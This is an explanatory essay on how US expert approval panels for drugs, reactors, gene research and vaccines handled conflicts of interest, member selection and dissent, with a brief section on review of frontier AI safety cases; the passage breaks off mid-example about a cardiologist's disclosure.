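# How Expert Approval Panels for New Technologies Handled Conflicts of Interest and Dissent

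## What is an expert approval panel, and what could it decide?

An expert approval panel is a group of specialists who review a new technology before its use is permitted. Since the 1950s the United States government has consulted such panels on nuclear reactors, new drugs and genetic engineering. Many members serve part-time and have careers in universities, hospitals or companies. They have knowledge that the government's own staff lack, but they also have investments, employers and professional loyalties, so panels have needed rules about whose judgement to trust and what to do when members disagree.

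Four American examples cover most of the range of powers that expert approval panels have. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine may go on sale, convenes committees of outside physicians and scientists. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) advised the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, on experiments that combine genetic material from different sources. These committees are all advisory, so the responsible official may reject their recommendations. But an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, which hears disputes over reactor licences, issues decisions with legal force.

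Officials consult outside experts partly for their knowledge and partly so that other people will accept the result. The FDA says on its website that its committees lend credibility to product review. NIH set up the RAC on 7 October 1974 in response to public worry about the safety of recombinant DNA, and NIH's *About Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* credits the committee's openness with "enabling public acceptance" of the technology. Because NIH is praising its own committee, this is weak evidence that the RAC changed anyone's mind, but it does show what officials wanted from it.

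The most knowledgeable candidate for a panel may not be the most credible. For example, the engineer who knows most about a reactor design may have received payments from its manufacturer for years. If the panel exists partly to reassure the public, including that engineer can weaken public trust even when the advice is sound.

### The rules for advisory committees

Congress set common rules for advisory committees in the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. Marchsteiner's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* explains that the Act generally covers any advisory committee that the President or an agency establishes or uses, provided at least one member comes from outside the permanent federal workforce. According to the General Services Administration's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) Brochure*, there are on average 1,000 committees with more than 60,000 members.

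Before it can start work, a committee must file a charter stating its objectives, duties, expected costs and end date. The Congressional Research Service's *Creating a Federal Advisory Committee in the Executive Branch* (2015) lists the other main requirements. The agency must announce meetings in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and normally open them to the public. Anyone may inspect the committee's papers and minutes, except material exempt under freedom-of-information law. The members must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view they represent.

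Balance is the hardest of these duties to enforce, because the phrase doesn't specify which points of view count. People have sued agencies over it, but whether the Act itself gives private citizens a right to sue is unsettled, according to *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a sourcebook from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS). A larger gap, according to the same sourcebook, is that the Act contains no conflict-of-interest rules. Those rules come chiefly from section 208 of the federal criminal code, which covers committee members who count as "special government employees".

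Under the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees*, committees should be "advisory only", and the official or agency in charge makes the decision.

Licensing boards fall outside this scheme because their members are NRC employees who judge cases. Congress authorised the boards in 1962. Under 42 U.S.C. § 2241, each board has three members, one experienced in running legal proceedings and two with technical or other suitable qualifications. The Commission, the appointed officials who head the NRC, may authorise a board to make intermediate or final decisions on granting, suspending, revoking or amending a licence.

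### A drug at the FDA

A company that wants to sell a new drug, the "sponsor", files an application with its data on safety and effectiveness, and FDA staff begin to review it. An outside panel sees the application only if the agency asks for one. The director of the division reviewing the drug usually decides whether to ask, according to the FDA, which has 50 technical and scientific committees and panels to call on. SAC Tracker's *About FDA Scientific Advisory Committee Meetings*, a guide for people who follow the meetings, lists questions that bear on the decision, including whether the matter is so controversial that a committee's advice would be highly beneficial and whether the agency lacks some special expertise.

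If the director wants a meeting, the FDA announces it at least 15 days ahead. The members receive summary information about the application and copies of the staff's reviews. The sponsor and the agency each prepare a briefing package, which the FDA typically posts online. At the meeting, the sponsor presents its evidence, members of the public may speak, and the committee discusses the FDA's questions, usually whether adequate data support approval. Members sometimes vote on whether the drug's benefits justify its risks, and they may instead recommend further studies or a change to the label. The FDA then makes the decision. It says it "generally follows" its committees, but the law does not require it to.

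This procedure lets the agency control whether a panel meets at all and what questions it answers. Critics have complained about how the FDA uses that control. McCaughan's 2024 trade-press column, *US FDA Wants Advice About Advisory Committees*, noted that the agency was busy correcting the "persistent misconception" that committee advice binds it, at a time when its drug centre had all but stopped holding meetings. A year later the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills objected that the FDA had first played down votes and was now playing down meetings on individual drugs, which it said give the agency indispensable input and strengthen its credibility. Both are opinion pieces, but when the FDA convenes no committee, there is no advice to overrule. A low count of overruled recommendations may therefore partly reflect questions the FDA never put to a committee.

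### A reactor at the NRC

A reactor application can pass through two panels, one that advises and one that decides. The older is the advisory panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS). The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, created it in 1953, and Congress wrote it into law in 1957, the year after the agency overruled it. The U.S. Code's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards; composition; tenure; duties; compensation* (2010) allows at most fifteen members, whom the NRC appoints for four-year terms. The committee has recently had fewer, and the transcript of NRC's *737th Meeting Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026) lists nine.

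When a utility applies to the NRC for a construction permit for a nuclear plant, the agency's engineers start their technical review and the Commission refers the application to the ACRS. The committee hears from the NRC's engineers and from the applicant's representatives. By law, it advises on the hazards of the reactor and on whether the proposed safety standards are adequate. It then sends the Commission a letter with the members' collective opinion, and the Commission makes the final decision.

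NRC's *A Compilation of Reports of The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards 1957-1984* (1985) collects more than 1,000 of the committee's reports in six volumes. In the foreword, David Ward, then the committee's chairman, described them as ranging from approvals, "often with caveats", for every plant in the country to comments on general technical problems. He added that a few "may have been unwise". Letters like these can include conditions and doubts that a show of hands would leave out, but they also make it harder for outsiders to see how the members' opinions were divided.

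The same application goes before a licensing board only if someone contests it. Anyone directly affected by the decision, such as a neighbour of the site, may request a hearing but must raise a specific disputed issue, which the NRC calls a "contention". The NRC's April rule, *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), limits the references to hearings in the agency's regulations to contested hearings.

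The chief administrative judge usually designates the board. According to an NRC brochure, it normally consists of a lawyer and two technical judges. The applicant, the objectors and the NRC's own staff all appear as parties, and the judges must keep the same distance from the staff as from everyone else. NRC's *Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Panel* says this is to avoid an actual or perceived conflict of interest. The board issues an initial decision. A party may appeal, and the Commission may choose whether to take up the appeal, according to NRC's *Hearing Decisions*.

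A board therefore does not have the final say, and an advisory committee may have more influence than its legal status suggests. The practical difference is that a board's decision stands unless the Commission steps in, whereas an ACRS letter has no legal effect until the Commission acts on the application.

Both reactor procedures are changing. Until recently, hearings began only after the NRC's staff had finished their technical review. Under a rule the agency completed in October 2026, hearings start as soon as practicable after the judges admit a contention. The agency aims to resolve most cases in about a year and the simplest in six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

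In May 2025 the President ordered the NRC to reduce the ACRS's functions to the minimum that its statute requires (quoted in NRC, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*). A rule implementing the order appeared on 17 November 2026. It will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives "significant adverse comments" by 17 December 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Federal Register Watch*, 2026).

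The largest change affects operating plants. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Report of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, every application to renew a reactor licence has gone to the committee, and its report has been public. The new rule would end that automatic referral, though the Commission could still ask for advice on an unusual case. Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, counts 85 renewals that would no longer need the committee's review. The rule would also stop the committee from starting general safety studies without the Commission's approval.

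Gayed, who writes for investors and welcomes the rule, argues that the ACRS had become a second regulator, re-checking work that the NRC's full-time staff had already done. The rule saves an estimated 87.5 review hours per renewal, about two weeks of one person's time, so the months of delay that Gayed also blames on the committee are a better argument for it. The ACRS's own chairman, Greg Halnon, has endorsed the rule, calling it "reflective of our mission" in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The drawback is that a committee that must wait for referrals can't open its own inquiries into hazards that the Commission has overlooked or would prefer not to discuss.

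### A gene-transfer trial at the NIH

NIH first asked the RAC to draft guidelines for the safe conduct of recombinant DNA research, and published them in 1976. Institutions that received NIH money for such research had to comply, and many companies did so voluntarily.

Later the committee also reviewed individual experiments on people. According to NIH's 2012 description, researchers registered a trial with an NIH office if they planned to transfer genes into patients and the trial was at or sponsored by an institution with NIH funding for recombinant DNA research. The RAC then reviewed the trial. If its written plan raised new or especially important scientific, safety or ethical questions, the members discussed it at one of their quarterly public meetings. They sent their recommendations through the same office to the NIH Director, who made the final decision.

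The RAC's leverage came from NIH funding, whereas the FDA and the NRC control permission to sell a drug or run a reactor. Recipients of NIH money had to follow the NIH guidelines, but a private company without such money could stay outside the system.

| Body | Subject | Legal force | Members | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA advisory committees | Drugs and other medical products | Advice to the FDA | 50 committees and panels, most of them for one field of medicine | Public meetings, at least 15 days' notice, time for public speakers |
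| ACRS | Reactor hazards and safety standards | Advice to the Commission | At most 15; nine in July 2026 | Public meetings since 1973; published letters |
| RAC (in 2012) | Recombinant DNA research and gene-transfer trials | Advice to the NIH Director | Scientists and physicians, with ethicists, patients and lay people | Quarterly public meetings; proceedings online |
| Licensing boards | Contested nuclear licences | Decisions, which the Commission may review | Three per board | Public hearings |

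### Terms for bias and disagreement

A *conflict of interest* is a financial, professional or institutional stake that could bias a member's judgement. A cardiologist who owns shares in the maker of the heart drug under review has a conflict, even if she would have voted the same way without them. Agencies can forbid some stakes. For example, the NRC does not let its licensing judges, or their spouses and minor children, own securities in nuclear utilities or in key parts of the nuclear industry.

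When a member has a lawful but awkward stake in a matter, the usual remedy is *recusal*, which means the member withdraws from it. For instance, some of the NRC's part-time technical judges take research grants, and they sit out any case that could affect the funder. A *waiver* officially permits a member with a known conflict to take part. The FDA might grant one to a specialist who has advised a rival company if hardly anyone else has treated the disease.

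*Capture* means the steady bending of a regulator or panel towards the interests of those it reviews. It can happen even when every member is honest. If a reactor panel recruited only from reactor manufacturers for twenty years, its members might all obey the conflict rules and still share the industry's assumptions about which accidents are worth worrying about.

Members who disagree with the majority may put their reasons in a *minority opinion*. For example, two members of a committee might write that a proposed site is too close to a city, while the rest find it acceptable. An *overruled recommendation* is advice that the deciding official did not follow, as happened with the reactor committee's advice in 1956. The law gives the official this power, and the official may know something that the panel did not.

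### Safety cases

Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems) do not face a panel of this kind, but researchers have proposed a document that one could review. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) define a *safety case* as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. It has four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments and the scope within which they hold. In one sketch, the objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. The argument is that the system could not cause such harm even if it tried, and the evidence includes test results and reports from outside experts who have attacked the system to find its weaknesses.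 The scope sets who may use the system and how much its abilities may grow before the developer must write a new case.

A safety case needs a reviewer other than its author, partly because the developer writes it and usually gains from its acceptance. The other reason is that deciding whether an argument is sufficient takes judgement, unlike ticking off a checklist, and a system counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing. Buhl and colleagues describe a sequence in which the developer produces the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker receives the result. They add that one body, such as a regulator, sometimes fills both of the last two roles. An advisory committee reviews the case and leaves the decision to others, while a licensing board both reviews and decides.

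Buhl and colleagues report critics' argument that safety cases can give false assurance because an adequate one is very hard to write and just as hard to review well. Practitioners in older industries such as nuclear power and aviation mostly consider safety cases effective, though there is little empirical evidence either way. The methods for frontier AI are at an early stage, and Buhl and colleagues say that developers and regulators still have to build, among other things, the capacity to review a case properly.

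## Who chose the members, and who was left out?

The official who appoints a panel's members shapes it before any conflict-of-interest rule applies. The rules can keep a shareholder from voting, but they can't add an expert whom nobody invited, and they don't cover a member who owns no shares and settled on an opinion years ago.

The law gives the official who chooses an advisory committee's members a lot of room. The committee must be "fairly balanced", and under federal regulations agencies should look widely for candidates and, for technical committees, choose people whose experience fits the committee's tasks. Many different groups can meet those conditions, and two lawful committees could give opposite advice on the same question.

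### Non-scientists join the RAC

The first RAC consisted mainly of scientists. It met immediately after the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where about 150 scientists from leading laboratories agreed on provisional safety rules for recombinant DNA work, and it spent its first year writing the NIH guidelines. For other perspectives, it relied on a separate, more varied committee that advised the NIH director. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the RAC, describes this arrangement in the foreword to a memoir by Fredrickson, then the NIH director. Outsiders could comment on the draft guidelines, as Walters did.

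The committee grew more mixed over the next two years, then changed decisively in late 1978. Joseph Califano, who oversaw NIH as Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, wanted non-scientists on the RAC itself. The National Library of Medicine says the committee was expanded on his orders, while Walters remembers "gentle prodding" of the NIH director. Several non-scientists joined, including Ray Thornton, a former congressman who later chaired the committee.

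Several scientists protested, among them Paul Berg, who had organised the Asilomar conference. They feared that lay members would not understand the science. They had reason to worry, since the RAC was revising an elaborate set of containment rules for laboratories, and a lawyer or a politician could not easily tell whether a given change was safe. But the scientists also had a stake in the outcome, because the guidelines restricted experiments that molecular biologists wanted to do. And biochemists aren't specially qualified to decide how much risk a laboratory's neighbours should accept.

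The new members most clearly affected the committee's standing. Before the expansion, Congress and some city governments were considering whether the RAC and its NIH staff were enough to oversee such a fast-growing field. Afterwards, in Walters's account, people came to see the RAC as broadly representative of public opinion, and it remained the central oversight body even though it was part of the agency that funded much of the research.

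Thornton's role in 1980 and 1981 is the best example of a lay member influencing an outcome. Some of the Asilomar organisers, who had urged caution a few years earlier, now wanted to abolish the RAC and make the guidelines voluntary. Thornton, by then the RAC's chair, and Fredrickson took a middle course, relaxing the guidelines further but keeping the committee. A few years later, a working group led by Walters, another member from outside laboratory science, drew up the *Points to Consider*, the framework the RAC used to evaluate gene-transfer trials on patients.

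The lay members do not appear to have made the RAC more restrictive. The guidelines loosened rapidly in the early 1980s, and Walters estimates that Asilomar and the RAC together delayed research by two or three years at most. Walters is a sympathetic witness, though, and a committee of scientists alone might have loosened the rules sooner.

### Seats at the FDA and the NRC

The FDA similarly mixes physicians, researchers and biostatisticians with patient advocates and consumer representatives on its committees. People who live with a disease can judge whether a side effect is worth bearing, which trial statistics can't settle, although some patient groups take money from drugmakers. An industry representative can share manufacturers' views but does not vote.

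Licensing boards have no seats for interested groups. Neighbours and the utility appear as parties before a panel, usually one lawyer and two technical judges, and neither side chooses its own judges. Excluding these groups makes it easier to keep the panel neutral. But a neighbour can influence the decision only by arguing a contention through a hearing, whereas a consumer representative at the FDA is entitled to join the discussion.

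Both designs depend on the appointing official to choose the kind of person each seat is meant for. Whether officials were doing this came into dispute in 2025 and 2026.

### The removal of the vaccine committee

Since 1964 the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on how to use vaccines. Insurers must cover the vaccines it recommends at no cost to the patient. On 9 June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Secretary of Health and Human Services, dismissed all 17 members, and he appointed the first replacements two days later. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) describes Kennedy as an anti-vaccine activist.

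The stated reason was conflicts of interest. Kennedy alleged that persistent conflicts had "plagued" the committee and that it was little more than a "rubber stamp for any vaccine", according to AJMC's *Conflicts of interest in federal vaccine advisory committees at historic lows*. He had also told senators that 97% of its members had conflicts.

Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, traced the 97% figure to a congressional report from 2000 about a single vaccine. They then used disclosures from 99 ACIP meetings between 2000 and 2024 to calculate the share of voting members present who had reported a financial tie to the company under discussion or to a competitor. The share fell from 42.8% at the start of the period to 5.0% at the end, which is less than one person at a typical meeting of about 14 voting members.

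The kind of tie matters as well as the number. Research funding was the most common kind, found among 10.1% of attendees over the whole period. Kanter and colleagues attribute this to the members' expertise, since the people who know vaccines best often run vaccine trials. The percentage of attendees with ties that bring personal income, such as consulting fees and shares, has stayed below 1% since 2016.

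These figures could be wrong in either direction. The CDC's records include past relationships, and its definition of a conflict may have widened over time, so the later rates may be too high. But the count also relies on what members chose to declare and leaves out non-financial stakes. Think Global Health's *Transparency misinterpreted* rejects as false another of Kennedy's claims, about omissions on members' disclosure forms, and links it to a 2009 audit of 2007 forms that covered all of the CDC's advisory bodies. The audit is still a reason for some caution about the older disclosures, if not about the committee that Kennedy dismissed.

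According to CIDRAP's *Despite RFK Jr claims, conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers*, critics of the removal agreed with Kennedy that conflicts are important but disputed that they were substantial on these committees. The committee also had a narrower remedy. According to CDC's *Conflicts of Interest Disclosures of ACIP Members*, the chair asked every voting member to disclose conflicts at the opening of each meeting and again before any vote. Members with a current conflict over a product were expected to recuse themselves from decisions about it. If one member had a tie to a manufacturer, the other sixteen could still vote.

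Besides changing the voting members, Kennedy ended medical societies' participation in ACIP's workgroups, which study the research and draft the wording that the full committee votes on. The societies had long sent liaison members to these workgroups. Kennedy called the societies "special interest groups". Liaison members had no vote, but they lost their influence over which evidence and wording reached the committee.

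The new committee soon gave different advice. In June 2025 it recommended that makers of flu vaccine stop using thimerosal, a preservative. In September it stopped routinely recommending the COVID vaccine and left the decision to each patient and doctor. In December it voted 8 to 3 to make hepatitis B vaccination an individual decision for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus.

### What the courts have ruled

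The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had already sued over an earlier change in vaccine policy, and they expanded the case to include the new committee. It is unsettled whether the Federal Advisory Committee Act itself lets them sue, but they brought their claim under the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows courts to review agency decisions. Judge Brian Murphy held that an unbalanced committee injures people with a direct interest in its work, and that they may therefore sue.

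Murphy (2026), in the preliminary ruling *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, found on 16 March that the groups were likely to win. The government had argued that the new members all held advanced degrees and came from varied clinical and research backgrounds. Murphy agreed that many were experts in their own fields, but judged the committee's balance against the work it had to do. ACIP's charter calls for members who know immunisation practice, vaccine research or vaccine safety. Only six of the 15 members appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines, and Murphy had simply assumed that the two newest were qualified. Those with no evident vaccine expertise included a psychiatrist, a paediatric cardiologist and an emergency physician.

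This reading makes "fairly balanced" more specific than the phrase is on its own. A court that had to decide which opinions about vaccines should be represented on the committee would be making medical policy. Murphy mostly avoided that by asking whether the members had the knowledge the committee's charter requires.

The order barred 13 appointees from serving and suspended the new committee's votes. It also blocked a January 2026 government memorandum that had cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11. Officials had issued the memorandum without consulting ACIP, and Murphy concluded that the CDC could not simply bypass the committee.

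The government appealed only the block on the appointees. In Woodward and Zorn's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026), the Justice Department complained that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". At a hearing on 6 October, Matthew Zorn told the appeal judges that ACIP could not meet because a court might also block anyone Kennedy appointed next. Some of the judges had doubts about the order. Chief Judge David Barron said it did not explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified, and that it was hard to know what harm the remedy addressed. Andrew Pincus, for the medical groups, called the order important protection for public health.

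Raymond reported that by then ACIP had not met since the March order, had cancelled two meetings and looked likely to cancel a third. The government said the committee lacked the quorum to issue recommendations on flu shots and other vaccines. A judge can stop an unbalanced panel from sitting, but the secretary still chooses the next one. The order did not bring the dismissed members back, so for the time being there was no working committee to give independent advice.

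### The peptide panel

A year after the removals, the FDA's Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee had the opposite problem, because several of its new members worked for businesses that sold the products under review. Compounding pharmacies mix medicines to order for individual patients, and the FDA keeps a list of ingredients they may use. In 2023 the agency in effect banned these pharmacies from using some peptides, short chains of amino acids that people inject hoping to heal faster, sleep better or have more energy. Many buyers turned to unregulated sellers, including suppliers in China. Kennedy, who oversees the FDA, supported wider access, and in July 2026 the agency asked the committee whether to add seven of the peptides to the list.

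*FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (Perrone, 2026) reported the panel's make-up more than three weeks before it met. The week before the meeting, RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, a newsletter for regulatory specialists, reported that FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest inside the agency. Academics and researchers usually fill these panels, but six of the eight most recent appointees to this one ran clinics that offer peptides, according to ABC News' *FDA advisers narrowly vote to add 6 peptides* (2026).

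The FDA's scientists advised against all seven peptides. For BPC-157, which the panel considered as a treatment for ulcerative colitis, they found only one trial of effectiveness, reported in a meeting abstract, in which 46 people received the peptide as an enema rather than an injection. For KPV, a peptide for inflammation and wounds, they found no human studies.

The panel nevertheless backed six of the seven. On BPC-157 the vote was eight to six, with one abstention. *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides* (Semuels, 2026) reported that the yes votes came largely from members who represent or advise telehealth companies, which stand to profit if peptides become widely available. If two yes voters had withdrawn, the vote would have been tied, and a third withdrawal would have reversed it. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reported that the other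 first-day votes were also close.

Supporters of the peptides argued that a ban sends patients to the grey market. Haleem Mohammed, a panel member and chief medical officer of the telehealth firm Gameday Men's Health, asked whether voting no would do patients greater harm. Adriane Fugh-Berman, a pharmacology professor who testified against the peptides, replied that a government would not endorse making heroin just because it was cleaner than the street version. Elizabeth Rebello, an anaesthesiologist on the panel, worried that the committee was responding to market demand instead of solid science.

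The grey-market argument has some merit, and a member with no clinic could have made it. But when people whose companies would gain make it, an outsider who can't check the evidence can't tell whether concern for patients or business interest produced the vote. The panel did reject one peptide, emideltide, for which the evidence was especially weak.

The peptide panel also shows a limit of the FDA's system for assigning seats. The industry representative cannot vote, but that does little to limit industry influence if the agency gives voting seats to people with commercial interests in the product. The panel's vote is only advisory, and the FDA must complete a public rulemaking before adding any peptide to the list.

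On 30 September 2026 the FDA began a national search for new committee members. The FDA (2026) published two notices, one seeking scientific and technical voting members for every committee with current or expected vacancies, and one seeking consumer representatives. The agency said it wanted to widen "the range of qualified voices and perspectives". Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, invited clinicians, researchers and "community voices" with real-world experience. Candidates for scientific seats must show expertise relevant to at least one committee.

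An open call is the broad outreach that federal regulations recommend. It should bring in people the agency would not have thought of, but it does not limit whom the agency picks. A phrase like "fresh perspectives" could describe a neglected specialist or the owner of a peptide clinic, and the public will not know which the agency meant until it appoints members.

### Telling a justified removal from a pretext

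An official who dislikes a panel's advice can reject it, but usually has to do so in public, against the experts' written reasons. Replacing the panel is easier. If the official accuses the members of conflicts of interest, removing them looks like a defence of the panel's integrity, and the next panel's agreement looks like independent support. The official can thus change the verdict without addressing the reasons behind it. In the vaccine case the advice changed within months, but that alone does not prove bad faith, because if the old members had been biased, an honest replacement panel would also have changed the advice.

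Kennedy accused the old ACIP of having conflicts of interest and of being a "rubber stamp," and the two complaints need different evidence. A conflict is a fact about a person, such as a consulting contract. Calling the panel a rubber stamp is an accusation of something closer to capture, which would show in its decisions over the years. Approving every vaccine for everyone would have supported that accusation. But according to a declaration that Murphy cites, the panel weighed the uncertain benefits and the cost of the HPV vaccine for adults aged 27 to 45 and did not make it a routine recommendation. That decision is relevant evidence, though one case can't settle the matter.

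Supporters of a mass removal can fairly reply that recusal does nothing about capture. If a whole committee shares a mistaken outlook, taking one member out of one vote won't help, and an elected government is entitled to choose its advisers. Whether the removal is justified depends on whether the official has shown that the committee shares such an outlook, and then on how the official replaces the members.

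To justify removing members over conflicts of interest, an official should be able to name those members, describe each tie and explain why recusal would not have been enough. Kennedy removed all 17 members when, on the latest figures, a typical meeting had less than one member with a reported tie. A secretary would have had a much stronger case in the early 2000s, when about two in five members at meetings reported one. That rate fell over the following two decades without a mass dismissal. Kanter and colleagues suggest that legal caps on conflicts at the FDA and closer public scrutiny may have helped.

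The choice of successors is even better evidence, because it shows what standard the official is applying. An official who removes members over ties to vaccine makers should be at least as careful about the ties of their replacements, and about ties on other panels under the same authority. Kennedy's department dismissed the vaccine advisers over financial interests, and a year later its FDA panel on peptides included clinic owners who could profit from a yes vote. Practising doctors may know the products best, as a defender might argue, but the same reasoning supports allowing vaccine researchers to sit on a vaccine committee.

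How the official chooses successors also matters. Murphy found that the government had replaced ACIP's members without the rigorous screening it had used for decades, and it named the first new members two days after the dismissals. A secretary who believed the old process had let in conflicted members would have reason to screen new ones more strictly.

None of these signs proves a motive. The medical groups alleged that the whole exercise was a pretext for installing people who shared Kennedy's views on vaccines. Murphy recorded this as their allegation but did not need to rule on it to find gaps in the new members' expertise. A court can compare a member's career with a committee's charter much more easily than it can establish why a secretary wanted that member.

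## What counted as a conflict of interest, and what did the rules do about it?

American law defines a conflict of interest more narrowly than ordinary speech, where the term can mean almost any reason to doubt someone's neutrality. Criminal law covers current financial stakes that a panel's advice could affect. An ethics rule about appearances covers looser ties, such as a consulting job that ended a few months ago, and leaves officials far more discretion.

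### The criminal statute

Section 208 of the federal criminal code, which Congress passed in 1962, makes it an offence for government employees to take part "personally and substantially" in a matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Part-time advisers count as employees, and giving advice counts as taking part, so a committee member can break the law by advising on such a matter. According to the U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), members must also count the interests of their spouse, minor children, business partners and employer, and of anyone they are negotiating a job with.

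The offence applies only if the matter focuses on particular people or companies, or on an identifiable class of them, and has a "direct and predictable effect" on the member's interest. The review of one drug meets the first condition, but a general talk on statistical methods does not.

In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009), a researcher sits on a committee reviewing a heart-rhythm device whose maker also pays his university to help develop a kidney dialysis device. He may take part because the committee's advice on the heart device won't affect the dialysis contract. He would have a conflict if the committee were reviewing the dialysis device. Goodwill towards a funder is not a financial interest under section 208, though an outsider might think he had much the same reason to please the company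 in both cases.

The regulations exempt small shareholdings. In the 2009 edition, a member could take part if the family's publicly traded shares in the affected companies were worth no more than $15,000 in total. The limit was $25,000 for shares in companies that were affected by the matter but not parties to it, such as a rival of the firm seeking approval.

A member whose stake is too large must withdraw or get a waiver. A member can get a waiver if the interest is too small to affect the integrity of their work. In 1989 Congress also allowed waivers for advisory committee members when the appointing official certifies that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. An official who badly needs a specialist can therefore accept a larger stake.

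### The appearance standard

FDA's *Procedures for Evaluating Appearance Issues and Granting Authorizations* (2016), a draft the agency has never finalized, explains the looser rule. A member has an "appearance issue" if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question the member's impartiality. Consulting for the sponsor in the past 12 months is enough. Being dean of a medical school that holds a grant from the sponsor is also enough, even if the grant is unrelated to the drug under review and the dean receives none of it. A close friendship with the drug's patent holder can count too.

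The agency then decides whether its interest in having the member there outweighs the doubt about impartiality. It considers how much money was involved, whether the tie concerned the product under review, how controversial the meeting is likely to be and whether another expert could do the job. These factors have no fixed weights, so two careful officials could reach opposite decisions about the same person. The agency can also let a member join the discussion but not vote.

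### What members report and what the public learns

Before each meeting, members list their relevant interests on Form FDA 3410, and FDA staff decide whether each member may take part. If the agency grants a waiver for a financial interest, it must publish the type and size of the interest, and its reasons for the waiver, at least 15 days before the meeting. It does not publish authorisations that let members take part despite the appearance of a conflict; officials say federal ethics regulations generally forbid this. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, reports that the FDA granted 123 of these authorisations between fiscal years 2018 and 2024.

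The system depends on members' honesty and memory. FDA officials told GAO that they do not check the forms against other sources, which they consider unreliable or not directly relevant.

### How the FDA's rules changed

Before 2002, an FDA official opening a meeting typically announced that a member had received a waiver but gave no details. A 1997 law called for fuller disclosure, and in September 2001 the consumer group Public Citizen threatened to sue the agency for failing to provide it. The FDA surveyed its advisers, and more than three-quarters said they would accept more disclosure. From January 2002, at meetings about specific products, officials had to say whether a member's tie was to the sponsor or a competitor and roughly how much it was worth.

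*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, a study by Public Citizen researchers in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, examined 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. Officials followed the new policy almost completely, but it did not require them to name the competitor, and the share of disclosures that did so fell from 54% to 1%. Rates of recusal and of declared conflicts barely changed. The public learned more about the ties, but most of the people who had them still took part. At least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings, while members withdrew in only about 1% of cases.

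Congress went further in 2007. The law, reproduced in FDA's *Conflicts of Interest*, allowed waivers only where a member's participation was necessary to give the committee "essential expertise". It also capped the exception rate, which was the number of waivers and similar exceptions divided by the number of places members filled at that year's meetings. The rate could not exceed 95% of its 2007 level in fiscal year 2008, and the limit fell by five points a year to 75% in 2012. If 16 of every 100 places had gone to members with an exception in 2007, the limit would have been 15.2 in 2008 and 12 in 2012. The law also set the 15-day deadline for publishing waivers. In *Comments on Disclosure of Conflicts of Interest for Special Government Employees*, Sasich and Wolfe had argued on Public Citizen's behalf that waivers should be published at least two weeks before a meeting, so that outsiders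 could judge them in time.

The agency's own guidance was stricter than the caps, which required only a gradual cut. FDA (2008) set out a step-by-step test that ordinarily excluded members whose disqualifying interests, including those of their spouse and minor children, totalled more than $50,000, however much the committee needed them. The earlier limit for investments had been $100,000. Staff were usually expected to document a search for an equally qualified expert with fewer conflicts. Some ties, such as running a trial of the drug under review for its sponsor, ruled out a waiver.

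Congress removed the caps in 2012, though they covered only the years up to 2012 anyway. Waivers remained rare afterward, so the caps alone can't explain the low numbers. According to GAO, between zero and almost 4% of meeting participants received waivers each year from 2015 to 2024. The decline in waivers doesn't show whether the advice improved or the panels lost expertise.

The FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance in 2019, planning to update it for the 2012 law, but had not replaced it by March 2026. The public can read the statute and the draft guidance on appearances of conflict, but can't read how the agency decides whether a member has a financial conflict. GAO recommended that the FDA publish its method and set a date for the new guidance, and the health department agreed.

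### A cardiologist with three ties

Suppose the FDA invites a cardiologist to a meeting on a new drug for heart failure. She consulted for the sponsor until four months ago. She owns $20,000 of shares in a company that sells a competing drug, and a third company funds a trial she runs at her hospital. Under its 2008 test, the last one it published, the FDA would treat each tie differently.

The meeting concerns one company's application, so it is a "particular matter", and the result will affect both the sponsor and its competitors. The cardiologist must therefore fill in the form.

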